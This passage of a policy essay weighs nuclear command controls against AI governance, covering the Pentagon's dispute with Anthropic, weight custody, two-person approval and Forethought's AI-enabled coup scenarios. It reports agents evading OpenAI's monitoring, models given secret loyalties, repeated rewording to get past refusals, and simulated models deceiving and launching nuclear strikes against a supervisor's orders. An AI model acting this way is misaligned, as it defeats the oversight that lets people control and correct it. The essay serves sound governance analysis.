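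The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to act. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out an expectation that staff would pause flagged activity if they could not clear the alert within 30 minutes. A model could do a great deal in that time. Letting the monitor pause jobs by itself removes the wait but causes more interruptions from false alarms. A halt also can't take back an email or a file that the model has already sent, or stop a copy of the weights running on somebody else's computers.

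The halt is only as reliable as the monitoring that triggers it. In October 2026, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research reported finding several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them look, but they were there at its invitation, and it decides what to do about their findings.

Control Room also shows that shared approval would require little new technology. Sastry and colleagues note that data centre software could enforce such rules without any change to the chips. OpenAI already has software that checks, each time a job requests output, whether the job may continue. It could also require signatures from three of five people at that point, and one of them could work for a regulator. But OpenAI could remove this requirement at any time as long as it ran the software. Preventing the company from removing an approver would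 require either a law mandating the signature or a lock in the chip.

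## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who controls a military AI model

OpenAI can remove one of its internal approvers whenever it likes. The Pentagon wanted similar freedom as a customer, to use AI models without restrictions from their suppliers. In early 2026, this led to open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and both sides accept most of them.

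### Two restrictions and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In its legal complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company also said it had never tested Claude for either use.

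Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, the government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. He also threatened to do nearly the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Two rivals, xAI and OpenAI, accepted "all lawful" terms that week, though OpenAI kept its own safety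 guardrails.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day.

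On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote a memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party. Hegseth made the formal designations the next day under two different laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here".

### What Anthropic could do from a distance

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but he gave no technical explanation of how it could. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not open, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. A delivered model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it.

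Claude Gov had weaker versions of the safeguards that Anthropic builds around its commercial product.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains each version, and the Pentagon tests it before approving it |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
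| Usage policy | A longer list of barred uses | Allows offensive cyber operations, for example, but bars the two disputed uses |

The two restrictions were therefore promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

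Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. If Michael's account is right, the phone call would have resembled a dual-key system for a narrow set of uses, with a company as the second party. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce a refusal. If the Pentagon had gone ahead anyway, Claude would have kept working, and the Pentagon would have been in breach of contract.

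### The California ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin provisionally blocked one of them in March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

By then the government had dropped its back door claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was the government's distrust of the company, which stemmed from its public criticism of the Pentagon. She held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also held that the law Hegseth had used did not cover Anthropic, because Congress wrote it about "an adversary" who might sabotage a military system.

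Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she objected to everything it did beyond that. She did not believe officials feared sabotage, since they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were still discussing work on the company's newer model, Mythos.

### The appeals court

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Hegseth had made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law applies when anyone might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs in a way that keeps it from working. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, was willing to assume that Anthropic's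 intentions were noble, but held that no bad motive is needed because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had told the court that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon has to keep taking new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, Anthropic's influence over its model is the security risk, because the company can't change the copy the military has today but could build a new restriction into the one the military will need next year.

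This is a better argument than Michael's. Pentagon testers would probably notice if a new version refused ordinary military tasks, but the Pentagon would then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and switching suppliers in a hurry. The testers might miss a refusal that appeared only in situations they hadn't thought to test.

But the argument applies to every AI company, including OpenAI, which has its own guardrails. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main difference was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon was therefore acting mostly on a prediction of what Anthropic's managers might refuse next. The majority thought the Pentagon could do so without first examining every contractor's possible uses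 of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, interpreted "manipulate" from the surrounding words in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit, and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems more natural, because under the majority's, a company manipulates its chatbot if it trains it to refuse even one kind of request.

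The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both interpretations can stand, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. The courts do disagree about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term.

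That sequence explains well why the negotiations ended. It explains the punishment less well, because a customer who can't agree on terms normally just buys elsewhere. But the majority was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin also had to consider Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went much further. Henderson did not address the question because she thought the designation was unlawful anyway.

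On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

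### A lock held by someone far away

General Lemnitzer feared in 1962 that losing a distant headquarters could leave American units unable to use their weapons. Michael has a similar fear, but the distant party is a company.

The fear applies less to Claude than it did to a bomb. A unit can't use a locked bomb until somebody far away sends the code, whereas a delivered copy of Claude keeps working unless somebody removes it, even if Anthropic goes out of business. The military becomes dependent on Anthropic over months, as its copy falls behind newer models.

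It matters more who the distant party works for. When Kennedy's advisers and generals argued about the codes, every possible holder was an American officer or official who answered to the president. Wiesner could therefore offer to move the codes down to the custodians if readiness required it. A president can move Anthropic's training into the Pentagon only by compelling the company, as Hegseth threatened to do. And the codes opened a weapon for any target the president chose, whereas Anthropic's terms allowed some purposes and not others.

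Pakistan's suspicion of American locks is a closer comparison, because Pakistan would also have depended on a device supplied from outside its government. But the Pentagon was better off, because it could test each model before relying on it.

### What counts as using a model

Both restrictions assume that someone can tell when the military is using Claude for a forbidden purpose. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, but a language model can contribute to an attack by summarising a report or putting a list in order, and the person who approves the strike may never know the model was involved.

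Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the data company Palantir, reportedly ran Claude when the war with Iran began. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Asked about Claude's part in that strike, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

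Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* also reported the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. On that basis, the strikes were probably not autonomous warfare. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Although many people presumably shared the work and some targets may have been on lists for years, a reviewer with very little time might approve whatever the system ranked first. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't specify how closely a person must review a strike for it not to count as autonomous.

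Amodei's ignorance is understandable, since Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could learn how the military was using Claude only if somebody told it. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation abroad as a reason to fear that the company would disable its software. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model and can't safely ask has no practical way to know whether the customer is keeping to the terms.

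### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the armed forces are accountable to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, while voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers. A supplier that bars two lawful uses now could bar a third during a war, after commanders have built their plans around its model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor "that reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on. Feaver's objection to generals who block a president's decision applies more strongly to a vendor, because generals are part of the government. Amodei himself agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

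Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer should not sign a clause permitting a use that it has never tested its product for and thinks is unsafe. Katsas worried aloud that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He meant this as a reason to distrust Claude's supplier, but it is an equally good reason to keep Claude from choosing whom to kill. Anthropic also did not try to stop the military from using other tools for these purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

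This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because the maker of a model probably knows more than its customers about when it fails. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from surveillance is a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority to answer it, though allowing "all lawful uses" would let the Pentagon's own lawyers answer it first.

Whether a refusal to supply amounts to a veto depends on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and two of them signed that week, so Anthropic's refusal at most forced the Pentagon to change suppliers. Claude kept working in the meantime, and Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported in April that the military was still using it in the conflict with Iran. If only one company could make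 a good enough model, or if every company refused the same use, a private refusal would decide what the military could do. Unlike banning the company, the Defense Production Act would at least address that problem, since it would make the company keep supplying the model.

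## What the nuclear cases share, and where AI differs

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who could overrule whom, as were most disputes about nuclear locks. The table compares the nuclear cases on who could act alone before the control existed, who held the code, who resisted it, how the control failed, and who remained free to act.

| Case | Who could act alone before | The control, and who held the code | Who resisted, and why | How it failed or could fail | Who stayed unchecked |
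|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American weapons in NATO Europe | An allied pilot on alert, or troops who seized a weapon | Coded locks from 1962; any level of command could hold the code | The Joint Chiefs, who feared losing touch with headquarters | Some weapons still had no lock in 1974 | Whoever held the code |
| Minuteman missiles | Two crews together, or one if no other crew cancelled its vote | Keys, votes and an unlock code, which did not come from outside until 1977 | Strategic Air Command, which feared that crews would lack the code after an attack | A panel set to zeros; sleeping partners | The command centres and the president |
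| American missile submarines | A captain with a cooperative crew | A code from ashore, fully in place by October 1997 | The Navy, citing poor communications and trust in its officers | No publicly known failure | The command centres and the president |
| British missile submarines | A captain with a cooperative crew | No lock; two officers check the order | The Royal Navy, citing honour; later governments, so that a submarine could retaliate alone | Two officers privately agreed when they would fire | The captain and crew |
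| Soviet and Russian forces | Perhaps some missile crews in the late 1960s | Commands and codes from Moscow, with several briefcases | Little sign of resistance in public sources | Plotters cut off the president's telephones in 1991 | Possibly the General Staff, in retaliation |
| Pakistan | Unclear | Locks that Pakistan says are its own; the code holders are secret | Pakistan distrusted American locks, and Washington would not share them | Short-range missiles have to be near the front | The generals |
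| The American president | The president | Proof of identity only | Opponents of reform, citing speed, allies and the constitution | Informal checks depended on one official | The president |

### What recurs in the nuclear cases

Demand for a control usually began with a specific fear. In NATO, Washington feared that allies might seize the weapons or that a disturbed individual might use one, and the locks partly addressed both fears. The Italian government, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, wanted some control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but the locks did not give it any.

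Fear alone was seldom enough to get a control working, though. The Air Force and the Navy both accepted the lock only once it became less of a burden or benefited them in some way.

Operators objected mainly that locks would make the weapons less reliable, but they mixed two different claims, that the lock might break and that the code might not arrive. In the memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner addressed breakage. He thought the devices were so simple that even a rushed installation would not make the weapons less reliable. This was a little optimistic, since batteries in the equipment later gave trouble. The worry about missing codes lasted much longer and helped to keep locks off submarines until the 1990s. Pride also played a part, as when Jerry Miller complained in his letter to the Naval Submarine League defending Trident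 that some critics "cast aspersions on the sanity" of the people who served with such weapons.

A control could also exist on paper without restraining anyone. The Minuteman panel set to zeros is the clearest example, and Blair gives others. In 1962 the Air Force called Minuteman's safety perfect, but that year's crew manual warned that a certain alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch already existed, and that one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. In response to a freedom of information request, the Air Force later released a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving its nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were probably minor mechanical faults, so the total is a poor measure of how close anyone came to disaster, but some were deliberate breaches of safety rules. Outsiders seldom found such gaps early, because the organisation that disliked the control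 also ran it and reported on it. AI companies are in much the same position with their internal reviews.

None of the American controls restrained the president. Air Force Global Strike Command says the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes to enable and launch a Minuteman III, but both answer to the president, as do the crews. The Soviet system partly restrained its leader, who probably needed a second briefcase to order a launch, but Russian presidents now choose who holds it.

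### The critics of the nuclear analogy

Many specialists doubt that nuclear history has much to teach about AI. Interest in the comparison grew in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied that the two technologies are very different and that the nuclear model would work poorly for AI.

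In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons for that view. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses will be commercial. A few countries can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from everyone else, but AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, rival makers may catch up, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. And AI's military value increases gradually, whereas even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

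Most of these criticisms are of treaties and agencies that try to stop a technology from spreading. Locks and two-person rules instead help an owner control something it already has, and they don't depend on a rare material. The point about ingredients therefore most weakens the case for putting locks in chips, which works only while a few firms make nearly all chips. It barely affects the idea that two people should approve any copying of a model's weights. The point about general use is more serious because it applies to every kind of lock. The point about degrees raises a practical problem, because everyone knows which objects are warheads, but somebody has to decide which models are dangerous enough to lock and revise that threshold as models improve.

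*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without being close. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often used it as a source of precise concepts or as a warning, not as a template. On this view, differences can be informative because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. The argument is sound, but the sample is biased in the analogy's favor because Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations, which leaves out most people who thought the exercise pointless. The review mentions coded locks only in connection with Ding's study of when the United States shared them.

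Fujimoto and Benz (2026) accept in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no historical analogy captures AI, but they use the nuclear one partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make conversation easier but can mislead people when the facts behind them have changed. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race. This warning applies to lock designers as well as strategists, because a coded lock is also all-or-nothing. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks the debate is sometimes too selective and that a wider look finds both valuable and irrelevant parallels. Telling them apart requires examining the differences one at a time.

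### One warhead, many copies

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead is missing from its depot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company keeps a model in 20 data centres, and that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing a copy to a thief. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 per cent. A country with 20 bomb depots and the same odds would face the same chance of a theft, but the thief would get only what was in that depot. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and can make as many more copies as there are computers to hold them.

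A permissive action link is built into the bomb, so it stays with the bomb if someone steals it. A company's logins, monitors and approval software run on the company's own machines, so they do not control a stolen copy of a model. Encrypting the weights would still protect a stolen copy, provided that the key stayed inside chips that the thief did not have. A military that discovers a leaked code can also change it, but a company cannot recall a leaked model.

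At the NATO airfields, locks on the bombs made up for weak custody. With an AI model, custody has to make up for weak safeguards, because they offer little protection once somebody has the file. The two-person rule therefore matters more for model weights than it did for bombs with good locks, since there may be no other protection if it fails.

Some developers also release their model weights deliberately. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues' point that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that models spread cheaply once their weights are out, whereas fission needs rare materials and complex plants. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that the Trump administration supports releasing weights, largely so that other countries adopt American rather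 than Chinese AI. A lock on one developer's model does little good if another developer publishes a model that is nearly as capable. Nuclear history offers no guidance on this problem, because no state made its weapons freely available or wanted to.

### A lock that has to judge purpose

A nuclear lock only has to check a code, because every use of the weapon requires the same permission. People use AI all the time, mostly for harmless things, and the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. A lock on ordinary AI use would therefore have to check what the user is trying to do.

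A two-person rule would be very hard to apply to AI requests because there are so many of them and so few are dangerous. Suppose that people send a model a billion requests a day and that one in a million is dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops one in a thousand harmless ones would stop 990 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones each day, and let ten dangerous ones through. If two people then spent a minute each on every stopped request, the company would need more than 4,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and only about one in a thousand of the requests they reviewed would be dangerous. Reviewers who see that many false alarms would soon start to approve requests without checking them properly.

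This difference badly weakens the precedent for everyday AI use. It matters much less for a few recognisable acts, such as copying weights, starting a very large training run or removing a model's safeguards, which are rare enough for two people to review each one properly.

Nuclear use is also unmistakable afterwards, and even a secret test leaves evidence. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949, although some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe it. AI misuse may leave no comparable evidence. The absence of any unauthorised nuclear explosion is some evidence that the nuclear controls work, but a company that had found no misuse of its model might have failed to notice it.

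Safeguards are also harder to separate from an AI model than early locks were from a nuclear weapon. Those locks interrupted a circuit, and an engineer could add one without changing how the bomb exploded. A model's habit of refusing certain requests is in the same weights as its skills, so its developer can't add the habit afterwards and be sure of leaving everything else unchanged, and a thief may be able to train it out while keeping the skills. A filter outside the model is easier to separate, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to take the filter with them. Later nuclear locks are a closer match, since designers built them into the warhead so that tampering would ruin the weapon. Nobody has an equally dependable way to make a model useless to someone who tampers with it, so the precedent is weak for stolen models.

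The Modern War Institute argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that "might outfox its creators". The outside testers who found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring were looking for ways an AI agent could get around it. The designers of nuclear locks never had to consider whether a warhead would try to bypass its own lock.

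AI work can also be split into steps that look innocent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, points out that finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and attacking the software, and that some ways of gaining power are close to ordinary lobbying. A model that sees one request at a time may therefore help with a plan it would have refused as a whole. Forethought suggests that AI companies log how people use their models and later review the patterns, with information about each user's job. This review would fail if someone spread the steps over three companies' models, because no reviewer would see them all.

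Launching a missile can't be disguised in this way, because an officer asked to turn a launch key knows what it is for. The nearest nuclear parallel is the loading error at Minot in 2007, when each group of airmen handled its own step and trusted that the previous group had done its step correctly. A second person adds little protection if each person sees only part of the task. This weakens the precedent for controlling work done through a model. It weakens it less for protecting the model's weights, because someone copying a complete set has to access the whole file or a suspicious number of its parts.

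### More time, but no commander in chief

Generals resisted locks because a missile could arrive within half an hour, leaving little time to respond. Few decisions about AI are so urgent. Waiting two hours for a second approver would lengthen a 100-day training run by less than 0.1 per cent. If a request to move model weights is wrongly refused, it can be approved the next day, while an order to retaliate may be too late after ten minutes. This strengthens the precedent considerably, since the objection that delayed nuclear locks for decades mostly doesn't apply to AI.

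There are exceptions. A company defending its network against a fast attack may need to act at once, and so may a military system that reacts to other machines. The Modern War Institute cites a 1960 warning from cyberneticists that human control might be "nullified by the slowness of our actions". Competition also makes small delays feel large. Managers who believe a rival is a few weeks behind may resent a two-hour wait as much, and as stubbornly, as any general did.

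Kennedy could also order the locks because the bombs belonged to his government. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, list private ownership among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, along with AI's digital form and rapid progress. Nobody has Kennedy's kind of authority over all AI companies. A legislature can pass a law, but companies abroad may be beyond its reach. This weakens the precedent, though perhaps by less than it seems, because even the Air Force, which was part of the government, gave Congress a misleading answer about its locks decades later.

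### Replacing the people a coup needs

Forethought's main argument concerns the requirement for a second person, the part of the nuclear precedent that looks most transferable. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders has been one of the main checks on power. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

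Forethought describes three routes by which this could happen. A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him, which would be easiest to justify in a war. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, and those models could then build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones. The routes reinforce one another. For instance, if an executive had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems, nobody would be left to notice a secret loyalty being inserted.

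In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why coup plotters today need to persuade soldiers. Soldiers don't want to fight one another and would rather be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations to convince them all that the coup has already succeeded. Some plotters call the generals together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for objections. In Moscow in 1991, the service commanders had privately agreed to disobey, and the plotters never recovered. Davidson says that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. Plotters wouldn't need to convince military robots, and he thinks it might be legal today to program the robots to obey the president.

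The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields like cyberattack and military planning. Its most alarming version also assumes machines that can replace soldiers. Armies will probably take much longer to automate than offices. But AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, so they may face a smaller version of the problem well before any army does.

A two-person rule is useful because the second person might refuse. An AI partner that obeys the same boss as the first person can provide the second approval, but it adds no chance of refusal. Adding more AI partners doesn't help much if they are copies of one model, because whatever fooled one would probably fool the rest.

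An AI partner could also be better than a person, since it would not doze through a night shift in a launch capsule or go along with a friend. But that advantage depends on who trains it and who can change its instructions. If the first officer's commander can do both, the two-person rule becomes a one-person rule in practice. This would be compliance in name only, like Strategic Air Command's use of all-zero codes for its locks.

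Nuclear locks did not constrain the president. People could accept this partly because the president still needed others to cooperate, even if few of them were well placed to refuse. If machines did the jobs of those others, the same locks would leave one person in charge of a force that nobody else could restrain.

Some governments may be tempted to automate even the use of nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute quotes a North Korean statement from 2022 that if an attack endangers the country's command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", and reports that some American analysts want an AI-enabled system for retaliation. The promise by Biden and Xi to keep nuclear decisions with humans would not obviously prevent a government from automating every role below the leader, because a president who gave an order to automated crews would still have made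 a human decision. Herbert Lin of Stanford University has complained that phrases like "humans in the loop" lack a clear definition.

Forethought proposes applying shared control to the people in charge. Orders to military AI systems would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a veto for judges, so that no individual could direct enough systems to stage a coup. Governments would also buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems could not spread through the whole force. A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could abolish these rules first. Forethought accepts that some leaders could do this, but argues that it would alert other powerful people, and that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. It also hopes that leaders will accept limits while nobody knows who will be in a position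 to abuse the power. American presidents since 1945 have been similarly uncertain about their successors and have still kept sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons, although they could always cite the short time available for a launch decision.

### Models that refuse

A warhead has no information about its target or the person giving the order, and it will explode for anyone who completes the required sequence. But developers can train an AI model to refuse certain requests no matter who makes them. Forethought recommends training models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build a hidden loyalty into a new model.

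Training a model to refuse could restrain leaders whom nuclear locks never restrained. A permissive action link stops a thief who lacks the code, but the president can have it unlocked. A model's refusal could stop a president or chief executive who has to use the model as its developer delivered it. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to comply, which strengthens the case for pairing refusal training with strict custody of the weights.

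Powerful people can get round a refusal, however. They can switch to a more obliging supplier, as the Pentagon was ready to do when Anthropic held to its terms. They may also be able to use a version with few safeguards. AI companies keep such "helpful-only" versions for their own staff, and Forethought expects executives to demand unmonitored access to them, arguing that they need to work quickly.

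An officer who invites a colleague to join an illegal launch runs a serious risk of being reported, but someone who can query a model in private can keep rewording a request without that risk. If each new wording had one chance in a thousand of getting past the refusal, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeded. Later nuclear locks limited the number of guesses, and a company can limit attempts by anyone who uses the model on its machines, but nobody can limit them on a stolen copy.

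Training a model to follow the law also leaves open whose reading of the law it should follow. When Congress voted to end the war with Iran in June 2026 and the president carried on, a military model trained that way would have had to side with one of them or refuse to take part. Forethought admits that it isn't clear what AI systems should do when authorities disagree, or when a model knows too little to judge. Human officers have the same difficulty, as Major Hering found, but they can call a lawyer or check the situation for themselves.

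Some evidence also suggests that models would make poor judges in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe two experiments with simulated conflicts. In the first, from 2024, all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In the second, a year later, 12 newer models would deceive without instruction and even launch a nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders. These models are now old, and their behavior in simulations may not match what they would do in a real conflict. But a system independent enough to refuse a bad order may also disobey a good one, a risk that warheads never posed.

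A secret loyalty would defeat the safeguard, since the model would refuse everyone except the person it secretly served, and testers would see only refusals. Forethought proposes "alignment audits", in which independent specialists look for hidden objectives with access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that trained it. An engineer can take a coded lock apart to find out how many codes it accepts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

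When one AI model refuses an order, other models can still carry it out. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need secret loyalty from only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Some of the rest would have to resist to stop the coup, and governments are likely to be much more nervous about training weapons to resist than about training them to refuse.
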